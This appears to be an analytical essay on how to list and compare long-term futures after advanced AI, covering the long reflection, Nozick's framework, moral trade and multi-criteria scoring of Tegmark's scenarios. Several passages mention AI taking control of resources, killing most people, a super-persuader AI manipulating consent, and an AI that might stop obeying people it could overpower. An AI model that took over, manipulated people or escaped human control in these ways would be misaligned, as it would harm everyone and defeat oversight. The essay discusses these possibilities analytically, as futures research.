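To prevent this, the groups could agree that nobody may start until all of them consent. But if each has a 95% chance of consenting to a given plan, again independently, the chance that all 100 consent is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Hanson worries that people would get used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal, and that a small group with a veto could keep it going forever. A rule requiring, say, two-thirds of the groups to agree would avoid the veto, but up to a third would then have to accept an irreversible choice they had rejected.

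One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests that society should always keep its options open, because a grand vision that seems excellent at the time may be a narrow dead end. Society would then not have to choose a date to end the wait, but people would have to judge viatopia as a permanent state rather than a stage on the way to something else.

Other readers doubt that the wait will ever begin. One objects that there is no "we" that could hold such a discussion, since most people are unwilling or unable to take part and the rest agree on very little. Another fears that companies will make irreversible changes before the public has agreed to slow down. Both objections are to relying on a worldwide decision, and individual governments could still work on some of the societal primary goods, such as lower catastrophic risk, without waiting for one.

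### When reflection ends in disagreement

Even perfectly safe reflection might not produce an answer everyone accepts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to expect lasting disagreement. One is that rival theories of wellbeing agree today partly because health and wealth increase wellbeing under all of them, and this agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both.

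The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same place and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, so today's agreement is poor evidence about whether people would still agree after much more of it.

Objective moral facts, if they exist, might help people agree, but Forethought thinks the correct view could strike most people as so strange that they would refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are no such facts, people who start from different intuitions and have different ideas of what counts as good reflection have little reason to reach exactly the same view. Even two people who both became utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, and so about what to do with a galaxy.

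In an interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill allowed that the reflection might end in a compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and flourishing and other parts to pure bliss. Postponing the choice could therefore lead to dividing the future.

### Nozick's framework

Nozick had already argued for division in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could design an ideal society, even if one ideal pattern existed. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes his alternative as a community of communities that people form and join voluntarily.

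In *The framework for utopia*, Bader reconstructs Nozick's argument, which begins with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them. The inhabitants can stay or imagine worlds of their own. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another stable world they would rather live in. Everyone in a stable world therefore thinks it is the best available, so Nozick counts it as a utopia. There will be many such worlds because people want different things, or want the same things in different proportions.

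In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds. The framework is a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force and fraud. A monastery, a commune and a city of gamblers could all exist within it, and each could have much stricter rules than the state, as long as its members were free to leave.

Bader shows that a community's stability is a sign of utopia only if its members can leave without cost or coercion. Suppose a woman values life in her community at 50 and life in another at 70, but moving would cost her 30. She stays, and her community looks stable, although she doesn't think it the best. Someone who stays because guards would stop her leaving provides even less evidence of a utopia.

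A right to leave is also of little use without somewhere to go. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, argues that people need a right to enter other communities and to found new ones, and notes that existing states already own most of the land. Future communities might also weaken the right to leave without breaking it, by designing members who never want to leave. Children can't easily leave, and an animal or a digital mind may have no way to ask.

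Communities also need some protection from each other. If they are completely open, one aggressive culture might absorb all the others, perhaps with the help of AI-generated propaganda. If they close their borders and filter what their members can read, they may survive as separate cultures but trap dissenters inside. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote a subsection of Ramsahoye's article, calls this the symmetry problem, because each defence against one danger increases the other. Aggarwal thinks a solution would need defences that block hostile influence and let everything else through, but leaves open whether that is possible.

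To enforce all these rights, Ramsahoye proposes a democratic world federation that would protect free movement, contain expansionist cultures and, if necessary, intervene against regimes that won't let people leave. People could leave any community but not the federation, which would do far more than Nozick's minimal state. It would have to decide which cultures are too aggressive and which regimes are too illiberal, so it would need a minimum standard that applied to everyone.

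Tegmark's benevolent dictator, which lets people move between sectors but not escape its rule, is an extreme case of the same problem. Defenders of the framework can answer that an enforcer needn't be a dictator, since courts, elections and a division of powers can limit it. These limits make the enforcer less dangerous, but they don't let anyone leave its rule, so a group that rejects the federation's minimum standard still has to live under that standard.

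### Near and distant resources

Communities might get in each other's way much less if they had all of space to divide. The essay *Stratified Utopia* contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children or seeing friends, with "exotic" ones, such as maximising the total wellbeing in the universe. People's mundane values mostly concern the Earth and the next few generations, and more galaxies wouldn't help satisfy them. For exotic values, a distant galaxy is as useful as a near one, and having twice as many is twice as good.

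A stratified utopia uses the resources near the Earth to satisfy mundane values and the rest to satisfy exotic ones. The Earth might look like today's world without extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out, people might live for centuries or have mechanical bodies. The most distant regions might contain vast numbers of simple minds in constant euphoria, or arrangements of matter with no minds in them at all.

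Suppose one group values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, while another group values them the other way round. Either group would get 101 from owning everything. The table compares these groups with two that both care mainly about distant resources.

| | Each group gets half of everything | One group gets everything nearby, the other everything distant |
|---|---|---|
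| The groups want different things | 50.5 and 50.5 | 100 and 100 |
| Both want mainly distant resources | 50.5 and 50.5 | 1 and 100 |

Each group can get 99% of the most it could have if the groups want different things, but if they want the same thing, their scores always add up to 101, so one can gain only what the other loses. A quarrel over nearby resources works the same way. Two religions that want the same hill in Jerusalem can't settle their dispute by dividing up the galaxies, unless one would accept something else instead of the hill.

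Bostrom and colleagues also argue that in a very rich world, whether powerful people give anything at all matters much more than whether they give 1% or 10%. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would give everyone a yearly income of $40,000. Many other values would be as easy to satisfy and would meet little opposition except over cost.

*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of its own scenario at about 5%, by multiplying rough guesses for four premises:

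0.75 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.30 ≈ 5%.

The premises are that resources go to those who value them most, that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence, that these values still favor different resources when the resources are divided, and that the division lasts. The third premise could fail even if people's own wishes stayed modest, because someone might tell an AI to make as much money as possible and it might claim distant galaxies to do so. The fourth, which gets the lowest figure, depends partly on whether a region is easier to defend than to conquer.

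The scenario also requires "firewalls" that stop information from the outer regions reaching the inner ones, so that life near the Earth can keep its character. Few people would accept this if they knew about it. People can't choose to join other ways of life that they don't know exist, so a right to leave would mean very little to them. Similarly, few people in Tegmark's 1984 scenario miss a technology they have never heard of.

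### Trade and threats

Groups could also reach a good division by bargaining. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) describes a moral trade as people with different beliefs exchanging commitments about actions that bear on those beliefs. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better as a result.

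In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Tomasik argues that groups with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting over who takes everything. If the two groups in the table that want different things fought with even odds, each could expect 50.5 before counting the damage. An agreement would give each of them 100.

Groups that want the same resources could still gain by finding a use that serves them both. Suppose one group wants bliss and the other wants wisdom. If they divide the stars equally, each gets half of what it wants. If they can instead create beings that are both blissful and wise, each might get 90% of what it could have achieved alone. Forethought calls this a "hybrid good", and doubts that one will exist when each group has a very exact idea of the best use of a star. People whose values are closer may even have less to trade. Two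 people who both value worship above everything else, but worship different gods, may find no compromise, while either could easily strike a deal with an environmentalist.

Bargaining also allows threats. Imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he loses resources that he would have used well. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Superintelligent AI might make contracts impossible to break, which would help people trade but might also let them bind themselves to carrying out threats.

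A few threats could undo most of the benefits of trade. Suppose that people devote 99% of all resources to good things and use 1% to carry out threats. If each unit of resources used for threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit used for good things does good, the total value is 0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The chance that trade leads to a mostly-great future therefore depends on which moral view is correct and on whether anyone carries out threats.

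| The correct moral view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, and bad things simply cancel good ones | Likely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, but bad things count far more than good ones | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, and good and bad count separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has no upper limit | Unlikely, unless the view can share resources with others | Unlikely, unless the view can share resources with others |

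These are Forethought's judgements, and the essay acknowledges that they aren't based on in-depth study of threats. Little public research exists, partly because discussing threats might encourage them. A law against threats is an obvious remedy, but Forethought isn't sure all the groups would agree to one or that it would last. Someone would also have to enforce the law everywhere, so a world that divides its resources by trade might need the same inescapable authority as Nozick's framework.

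Trade also depends on consent, and advanced AI could make consent less meaningful. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that an agreement might count as valid only if the person had a capable AI adviser or an AI guardian had approved it. Even fair bargaining would leave out a view that nobody with power holds. This is more likely to happen if only a few people have power.

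### Dividing before or after reflecting

People could reflect first and divide the universe afterwards, but reflection may make a division harder to agree on. Most people today have no use for a distant galaxy and might give up their claim to one for a comfortable life. Forethought expects that very rich people with superintelligent advisers may come to hold values by which more resources are always better. Many more groups would then want the same galaxies, and there would be less to gain from trade.

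An early division would avoid this problem, but the people making it would know less about what they were giving up. They would also start from today's distribution of power, unless they first agreed to change it. MacAskill has suggested giving everyone alive an equal share of the universe and letting them trade. He and Moorhouse think humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so ten billion people would get two each. He wasn't sure this was the best process, because many owners might miss the correct answer about what to do with a galaxy, if there is one.

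People could divide only some resources early. They might guarantee everyone a secure share of the resources near Earth, which most mundane values require, and leave the distant galaxies unclaimed until they had reflected longer. This keeps many of the gains of both dividing and postponing, but it requires somebody to guard the galaxies in the meantime.

### New rows in the table

Neither approach avoids the table altogether. A long reflection of 10,000 years could span about 400 generations, if people still had children at 25, and an analyst could score it for welfare, self-rule and technology like any other future. It might score well on welfare, but its score for self-rule would depend on who guarded it. The policy of holding a long reflection is only as good as the futures it is likely to lead to, and these include some in which the guards never give up their power.

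A divided future would contain some of Tegmark's futures as regions. One planet could have the shared property of his egalitarian utopia, and another could have medieval farms. But the Gatekeeper, 1984 and Conquerors each require control over everyone, so none of them could be limited to one region. People who agree to a division have therefore already rejected those three futures.

The proposals can still be better than the options in the other rows. Someone who gives equal credence to mundane and exotic values could favour a stratified utopia because it achieves 99% of what is possible on either view. But someone who thinks that no benefit can make up for extreme suffering would find the whole arrangement unacceptable if even one distant region allowed such suffering, and giving them a galaxy of their own wouldn't change that.

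## Which futures get on the list

Tegmark's table has no row for a long reflection or for a universe divided among different groups. Other people have compiled their lists quite differently, and the method affects how many bad futures a list contains and what is wrong with them.

### A tree of yes-or-no questions

The online essay *Ranking the endgames of AI development* sorts possible futures for the next few centuries into 12 outcomes. Its author first listed every outcome that came to mind, then drew a tree of 11 yes-or-no questions to check that nothing was missing. The questions include whether anyone builds superintelligence, whether AI takes control of the planet's resources, whether it then kills more than 99.9% of people, and whether humans end up better off than in 2025.

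The author ranks the outcomes by personal preference. In the best one, superintelligence serves society's values and also respects animals and any conscious AIs. A world without superintelligence comes third. Extinction comes tenth, ahead of two futures in which people survive in extreme misery.

Eleven questions with two answers each have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of answers. Many of these can't occur. For example, an AI can't take over if nobody builds it. A tree leaves out the impossible combinations by putting each question only on the branches where it applies. If every question appeared exactly once in the tree, each would split one branch in two, and 11 questions would produce 12 outcomes.

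But this also merges futures that differ in important ways. "No superintelligence" is a single outcome, although three of the other questions still apply: whether most people find life worth living, whether they are better off than in 2025, and whether society cares about animals. The answers could divide it into up to eight outcomes. Tegmark's "1984" and "egalitarian utopia" scenarios both fall under it and so share third place, though hardly anyone would rank them equally.

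The cut-offs are also a problem because a small difference can move a future three places in the ranking. Suppose an AI takes over and leaves people worse off than today. The outcome is a tyranny and ranks eighth if 51% of them would rather be alive than dead, but it ranks eleventh, below extinction, if only 49% would. The author accepts that the categories overlap in value, so the best world in one category may be better than the worst world in a higher-ranked one.

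### Catalogues, maps and clusters

*60+ Possible Futures* is an open catalogue whose author accepts any reader's suggestion that doesn't substantially overlap with an existing entry and seems at least 0.01% likely. It has grown to 73 entries, ranging from a treaty that limits computing power to aliens who melt every computer on Earth. Overlap is a matter of judgement. The author at first turned down a future in which AI withdraws into physics beyond human understanding, because it resembled one in which AI leaves for a distant galaxy, but the list now includes both.

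Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 26 futures on a chart, and users can add 8 routes to an AI takeover. A future's position depends on how much control humans keep and how well they fare. If one future is better on both, it dominates the other on the chart. The chart shows nothing else, so two futures could share a spot even if intelligent robots were slaves in one and free in the other.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the EA Forum in 2026, groups hopeful proposals into five clusters. (AGI is AI that roughly matches humans at intellectual work.) Two contain pluralist frameworks like Nozick's and waiting states like viatopia. In a third, abundance and better tools for negotiation make cooperation worthwhile. In a fourth, humanity agrees to a limited share of the universe and leaves the rest to its AI successors. In the last, AI works out what people would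 want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

The five clusters allow 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations. Some clusters conflict, since a bargain that permanently fixes the structure of the future leaves little room for people to keep moving between communities. Others make each other easier to achieve. For example, pluralism needs someone to enforce the right to leave, but this would take less enforcement if people no longer gained from attacking their neighbours. So a flaw in one cluster needn't be a flaw in every future that includes it.

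### Stories written with experts

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, described just two futures in detail. It interviewed experts and revised the stories over several rounds of feedback. In the first, people build powerful "Tool AI" that assists them but rarely acts on its own. In the second, decentralised and defensive technologies advance fastest, an approach called d/acc. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the stories, which run to 2035, as starting points for criticism, not predictions.

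*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. The team began with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research and whether the major powers sign a safety agreement. Each factor is yes-or-no, so there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into about ten groups, and revised these with the help of 20 experts.

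Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128. The team ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would be unlikely to race for a technology that improved slowly. It also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre for Future Generations explains that it omitted this outcome because misuse matters more to policymakers and the list had to stay short, "not because it is unlikely". The scenarios therefore don't show that freely downloadable models are bound to be misused on a large scale.

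### Starting from the outcomes

Climate researchers have a method that makes it harder to overlook the good futures. *The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) presents five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which describe how society might develop this century. The researchers first chose the outcomes, defined by how hard it would be for a society to cut emissions and how hard it would be to cope with a changing climate. Then they worked backwards to the populations, institutions and technologies that could produce each combination, and revised the stories until they fitted.

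| Pathway | Cutting emissions | Coping with climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Easier | Easier |
| Middle of the road | In between | In between |
| Regional rivalry | Harder | Harder |
| Inequality | Easier | Harder |
| Fossil-fuelled development | Harder | Easier |

Someone who uses this method has to look for a plausible story for every corner of the grid, including the one where both problems are easier. The method could also be applied to long-term futures, with safety and self-government as the two outcomes. A list that starts from stories may have no future that is both safe and self-governed because nobody tried to write one. If people tried hard to write one and kept failing, that would be some evidence for Yampolskiy's view that the two conflict.

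A grid guarantees variety only in the outcomes its makers chose. O'Neill and his co-authors acknowledge that starting from sustainable development in general might have led them to somewhat different pathways. They also observe that earlier sets of climate scenarios shared many themes, which may show that the themes are important or that researchers are stuck in one way of framing the subject. Lists of AI futures also borrow from each other. *60+ Possible Futures* draws on Conn's summary of Tegmark's twelve futures, so a future on both lists hasn't occurred to two people independently.

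### Four tests for a list

A reader can check whether the futures on a list exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, and whether each one would last and includes a way of getting there.

| Kind of list | Do the entries exclude one another? | Do they cover everything? | Would they last? | Is there a route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of questions | Mostly | Yes, but some are very broad | Mostly, for a few centuries | No |
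| Open catalogue | No | Not necessarily | Some would | A sentence at most |
| Clusters of visions | No, by design | No | Some would | Rarely |
| Stories written with experts | Not always | No | They stop by 2035 | Yes |
| Climate pathways | Yes | Only for the two chosen outcomes | They stop in 2100 | Yes |

Overlap between futures on a list is harmless until someone adds up their probabilities. Readers of the catalogue are invited to consider how likely each entry is. It has separate entries for AI that develops slowly, AI that does all the work while humans retire, and AI that carries out only the policies people vote for, but all three could come true together. If a reader gives them 30%, 20% and 10%, the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Foresight's two stories also overlap, and the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)*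 (2025), a podcast episode with one of their authors, covers ways to combine them.

Categories of beliefs about the future overlap, just as categories of futures do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) divides experts by whether they expect AI to let one actor dominate the world, to escape human control, or to replace human workers without overturning civilisation. Many experts hedge between these doctrines.

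Each entry on the list has to be narrow enough for one verdict to fit every future in it. Otherwise a reader may reject a whole category, such as all worlds without superintelligence, because of its worst member. A list with only "extinction" and "no extinction" covers every possibility, but it is almost useless because the entries are so vague.

The stability test matters because an entry that won't last can't be judged on its own. A commenter on *Ranking the endgames* pointed out that "major catastrophe", in ninth place, is an event from which humanity might recover. The author agreed that it was an outlier, but had in mind states that last for centuries or perhaps a millennium. The choice of period can change the order. Suppose that life under the AI tyranny in eighth place is worth 1 unit a year forever. After the catastrophe, life is worth nothing for 500 years, and then there is an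 even chance of a recovery to 10 units a year. Over 500 years, the tyranny is ahead by 500 to 0. Over 10,000 years, it totals 10,000, while the catastrophe has an expected total of

0.5 × 10 × 9,500 = 47,500.

People may also like a future only because they expect it to end. Nearly every expert interviewed about Tool AI preferred it, at least for the near term. In the comments on the Foresight Institute's announcement, a member of the project's team said that people saw Tool AI mostly as an interim solution and might have reacted very differently if it had been "locked in forever".

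Most of the hopeful visions in the EA Forum survey fail the last test. They describe a good world, or a process that should lead to one, but skip the dangerous period in which AI is advancing and who will hold power is undecided. An organiser writes in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* that they had still not heard of any especially plausible course of events in which human interests are respected after AGI. *Plan A*, a scenario from the team behind the forecast *AI 2027*, attempts to describe one. Tremlett (2026) introduces it in *AI 2040* as a best guess at how humanity should handle the creation of superintelligence. A future may be possible even if no one knows a route to it, but a critic can fairly ask why it belongs in a table of options.

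### Costs that an author wrote in

Some costs of a listed future follow from its defining features, so removing them would make it a different future. Other costs are details the author added.

Detailed descriptions are especially likely to contain something objectionable. Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of accepting any one feature of a future, independently of the rest. The chance that the reader accepts every feature is 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% for a future described with six features and under 4% for one described with 15, even though the extra detail doesn't make the underlying idea any worse.

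We can find out which kind of cost we are dealing with by trying to remove it. Tegmark's Gatekeeper blocks rival superintelligences but would let an asteroid wipe out humanity. Suppose its builders tell it to deflect asteroids too. A machine that can police AI research worldwide could probably do that, and nobody would lose any freedom. The new Gatekeeper is safer and no worse in any other respect, so it dominates the original. *60+ Possible Futures* lists one AI that only prevents the creation of another AGI and a second that steps in only when humanity as a whole is at risk, and one machine could do both jobs.

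Engineered pandemics are harder to deal with because, to prevent them, the Gatekeeper would have to watch laboratories and decide which research was too dangerous. Many people would accept that, but they would be giving up some privacy and self-government for safety, so this version doesn't dominate the original.

Technology stalls under a Gatekeeper because its purpose is to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, so people can't have the things that only a superintelligence could invent. The Gatekeeper could share its own inventions, but then people would depend on it much as they depend on the benevolent dictator.

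The ban needn't last forever, though. The builders could program the machine to stop enforcing it if nine-tenths of humanity voted for that in three successive generations. Later generations could then end the ban, but someone might manipulate the votes. The catalogue's own solution is an AI that makes it permanently impossible to build AGI and then destroys itself. It's unclear from the entry what would stop people from trying again once that AI was gone, so this may not be a coherent option.

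A better Gatekeeper than Tegmark's therefore stays on the list, but it still has a grave cost. The same is probably true of the benevolent dictator. Denying people self-government is part of what makes it a dictator, and removing that feature produces something like the catalogue's "Democratic AI", which carries out a policy only if a majority votes for it. In principle, Democratic AI could provide the same health and technology as the dictator, along with self-government. But majorities can mistreat minorities, and the AI would have great influence over the vote because it would write the proposals and predict their results. It would also have to keep obeying people it could easily overpower. If nobody can build such an AI, Democratic AI is coherent but not an available option.

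The climate pathways avoid some bundling by leaving out climate policy. Researchers can then combine each kind of society with different policies and see which problems come from the society and which from the policy. A table of AI futures could do the same by separating what an AI can do from the rules it follows.

### Why counting bad entries proves nothing

Globaia concludes from its chart that "most scenarios involve surrendering control", but that depends on which futures the chart lists. If 14 of its 26 futures involved surrendering control, the share would be 54%. Adding the 8 takeover routes would raise it to 22 out of 34, or 65%, without making a takeover any more likely.

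The share of entries in which humanity dies out varies just as arbitrarily.

| List | Entries in which humanity dies out | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's table | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Open catalogue | 11 of 73 | 15% |
| Tree of questions | 1 of 12 | 8% |
| Clusters of positive visions | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The survey in the last row collected only hopeful visions, so its result doesn't show that humanity is safe. The other rows are no better as estimates. The catalogue has one entry in which a conscious AI turns everyone into paperclips and another in which an unconscious AI does, and merging the two would lower its share of futures in which humanity dies out. That share also depends on how the catalogue's author defines dying out. Tegmark's Descendants future ends with no humans left, but the catalogue lists its version under futures in which "we survive, but we're very different humans".

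An entry on a list of futures can have almost any probability. If one good future had a 70% chance and eleven bad ones shared the other 30%, 92% of the entries would be bad even though a good future was likely. The last-placed outcome in *Ranking the endgames* is an AI with the goal of maximising human suffering, which would require someone to swap a plus and a minus sign in the AI's goals by mistake. *Ranking the endgames* calls this extremely unlikely, but it is still one of the twelve entries. AI progress did not level off by late 2026, but a scenario in which it did is still one of the Centre for Future Generations' five.

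People can mistake a listed future for a forecast, as happened with climate researchers' highest emissions scenario, which had always been a worst case. Researchers dropped it in 2026 on the grounds that cheaper renewable energy and new policies had made it implausible. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, recounts that the president of the United States then announced that a United Nations committee had admitted its projections were wrong. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) calculates that current policies lead to roughly 1.7°C less warming by 2100 than the old scenario did. He attributes only about 0.7°C of the difference to real progress, and the rest to the old scenario never having been particularly likely.

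Removing a scenario with a bad outcome from the list doesn't rule out that outcome either. The highest of the seven new scenarios leads to about 3.3°C of warming, but the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C because the climate's response is uncertain. The researchers who designed the new set assign no probabilities to its scenarios and accept that the future may fall outside their range.

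## Scoring and weighting unlike costs

People who agree on a list of futures still have to decide how much self-government they would give up for a given gain in safety. Multi-criteria decision analysis makes such judgements explicit by turning them into numbers. Analysts have used it for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste and how to plan a local authority's budget.

The analyst chooses the options and the criteria, scores every option on every criterion, gives each criterion a weight, and combines the scores. The usual rule is a weighted sum. If *s*ᵢ(A) is the score of option A on criterion *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that criterion, the total is

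*S*(A) = *w*₁ × *s*₁(A) + *w*₂ × *s*₂(A) + … + *w*ₙ × *s*ₙ(A).

The weights normally add up to 1. Finally, the analyst does a sensitivity analysis, varying the scores and weights to see whether the result changes.

The table applies the method to four of Tegmark's futures, with invented scores from 0 to 10.

| Future | Safety | Welfare | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | 9 | 10 | 1 |
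| Gatekeeper | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Egalitarian utopia | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 1984 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The egalitarian utopia gets only 2 for safety because it may not survive the arrival of superintelligence. Its 8 for welfare is based on the people and leaves out the robots that work for them. If the robots were conscious and miserable, that score would be far too high.

The Gatekeeper dominates 1984, since it is equally safe and better on the other two criteria. The benevolent dictator also dominates 1984. 1984 therefore can't come first in a weighted sum, whatever the weights. None of the other three futures dominates another, so the choice between them depends on the weights and on the rule for combining the scores.

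### Rules for combining the scores

| Rule | Benevolent dictator | Gatekeeper | Egalitarian utopia | 1984 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores, all counting equally | 20 | 17 | 19 | 9 | Benevolent dictator |
| Weight safety 0.2, welfare 0.3 and self-government 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 2.3 | Egalitarian utopia |
| Multiply the scores | 90 | 180 | 144 | 12 | Gatekeeper |
| Require at least 3 on every criterion | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Gatekeeper |
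| Require at least 6 on every criterion | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | None |

Three different futures can come first without any change to the scores. Adding the scores lets a high one make up for a low one, so the dictator's 10 for welfare compensates for its 1 for self-government. Multiplying them, as in the model that treats the value of the future as a product, makes this much harder. The Gatekeeper does well under multiplication because it has no very low score.

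According to the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), adding scores makes sense only if people can score the options on each criterion without knowing the options' scores on the others. For example, most diners can choose a main course without seeing the wine list, but they may need to know the main course before choosing a wine. British officials used the manual until *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* replaced it in 2024.

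Safety fails this test if it means the chance that a future will last. Most people would want a happy world to last and a world of constant torture to end soon, so they can't tell whether more safety is an improvement until they know about welfare. One solution is to take safety out of the sum and treat it as a probability. Suppose a safety score of 9 means a 90% chance of lasting, and a future that doesn't last is worth nothing. The dictator now wins easily, because multiplying that chance by the sum of the other two scores gives it 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, compared with 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 for the Gatekeeper and 0.2 × 17 = 3.4 for the utopia.

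Multiplying scores also requires a meaningful zero. If an analyst adds 10 to every score, the gaps between the futures and their order in any weighted sum stay the same. But the products become 4,180 for the dictator, 4,104 for the utopia and 3,840 for the Gatekeeper, which reverses their order. Anyone who multiplies scores should therefore be able to say what zero means, for example that the future is no better than extinction.

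An analyst can also combine two rules, for example by removing every future that fails a minimum and then adding up the scores of the rest. The benevolent dictator wins if the minimum on every criterion is 1, the egalitarian utopia wins if it is 2, and the Gatekeeper wins if it is 3, 4 or 5. No future meets a minimum of 6. British officials use a similar filter under *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, dropping any option rated red for failing a critical requirement before they weigh up the others. That is reasonable when the requirement is clear, such as a legal limit on pollution. It is much harder to say what separates a 2 for self-government from a 3, although the winner may depend on it.

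### What a weight measures

The weight of a criterion has to reflect both the difference between the best and worst options and how much that difference matters. Saying that safety matters more than comfort isn't enough to set a weight, because it doesn't specify how much safety or how much comfort. A family buying a car may care about safety more than anything else, but if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, safety should hardly affect their choice.

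Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whose 1976 book was the first full account of the method, therefore had people compare improvements. In the version now known as swing weighting, a person imagines an option with the worst listed level on every criterion. They then choose the criterion they would most like to raise to its best listed level. They give that improvement, or swing, 100 points and score the other swings against it.

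In the example, the swings are from 2 to 9 for safety, from 2 to 10 for welfare and from 1 to 9 for self-government. Suppose someone gives the swing in self-government 100 points, welfare 87.5 and safety 62.5. Dividing each by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. This person values going from 2 to 9 on this safety scale less than going from 1 to 9 on self-government, which doesn't imply that they value safety least in general.

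In the manual's procedure for setting weights as a group, each member writes down a number before any discussion. The members then reveal their numbers, and those with the highest and lowest explain their reasons. After a general discussion, either the person responsible for the decision or a few people who can take a broad view set the final weight. The manual leaves open whose preferences should count, which it regards as ultimately a political choice.

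People are bad at taking the range of outcomes into account unless the method makes them do so. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments from 1995 that compared three ways of eliciting weights. When people rated the importance of each criterion directly, their weights didn't change with the range. With swing weighting the weights did change, but less than they should have. This mistake is especially likely in tables of long-term futures, because a word such as "safety" can cover anything from a slightly lower risk of war to the survival of humanity.

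### When deleting a bad future changes the winner

Analysts often rescale the scores so that the worst listed option on each criterion gets 0 and the best gets 1. With swing weights of 0.25 for safety, 0.35 for welfare and 0.40 for self-government, the egalitarian utopia scores 0.66 and the benevolent dictator scores 0.60.

Suppose the analyst deletes 1984. It was in last place and two other futures dominated it, so nobody was going to choose it. But it had the lowest welfare score, 2, and without it the lowest is the Gatekeeper's 6. The utopia's score of 8 was three-quarters of the way from the worst score to the best, and is now halfway.

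| Future | With 1984 on the list | 1984 deleted, same weights | 1984 deleted, weights adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian utopia | 0.66 | 0.575 | 0.59 |
| Benevolent dictator | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gatekeeper | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

The dictator now scores higher, 0.60 to 0.575, although neither future has changed. This is rank reversal, which happens when adding or removing one option changes the order of some of the others.

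The mistake is to keep the old weights. The 0.35 weight was for an eight-point swing in welfare. The swing is now four points, so its weight should be half as large relative to the others. Dividing by the new total gives weights of about 0.30, 0.21 and 0.48, and the utopia leads again, as the last column shows.

Fixed scales avoid the problem. If 0 and 10 keep the same meaning whichever futures are on the list, deleting one can't affect the scores of the others. The Department for Communities and Local Government suggests setting the bottom of a fixed scale at the lowest acceptable level and the top at the highest feasible one. An analyst would reject any option below the bottom, and could usually add up the scores of the rest. The scores would also show how far each future fell short of the best feasible level on each criterion. But people would have to agree on both levels first. An analyst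 who has already rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 can keep that scale when the list changes and let a new option score below 0 or above 1.

Rank reversal has been controversial since the 1980s. In *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, Aires and Ferreira (2018) reviewed 130 articles on it, 99 of which concerned the analytic hierarchy process, a method in which people compare options two at a time. In its standard form, the scores on each criterion must add up to 1, so adding an option changes all of them. Some researchers proposed adjusting the weights whenever the list of options changes, and others dividing each score by the best one instead of by the total. Luis Vargas, who helped develop the method, argued that reversals are an acceptable feature of human behaviour.

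Vargas has a point when a new option provides information. Someone who learns that a future with both high safety and high self-government is feasible might reasonably reconsider giving up either. But removing 1984 from the example gives us no new information about the utopia or the dictator. Rank reversal could be a serious problem for an open catalogue of futures that rescaled its scores in this way, because anyone could change the winner by suggesting a future that nobody wanted.

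### Whether one scale is possible

A weighted sum gives every future a single number, so for any two futures, either one has a higher total or they are equal. Some philosophers deny that all values work like this. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) develops an earlier argument for this view, called the small-improvement argument. One of her examples is a choice between careers as a lawyer and a philosopher.

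1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good either.

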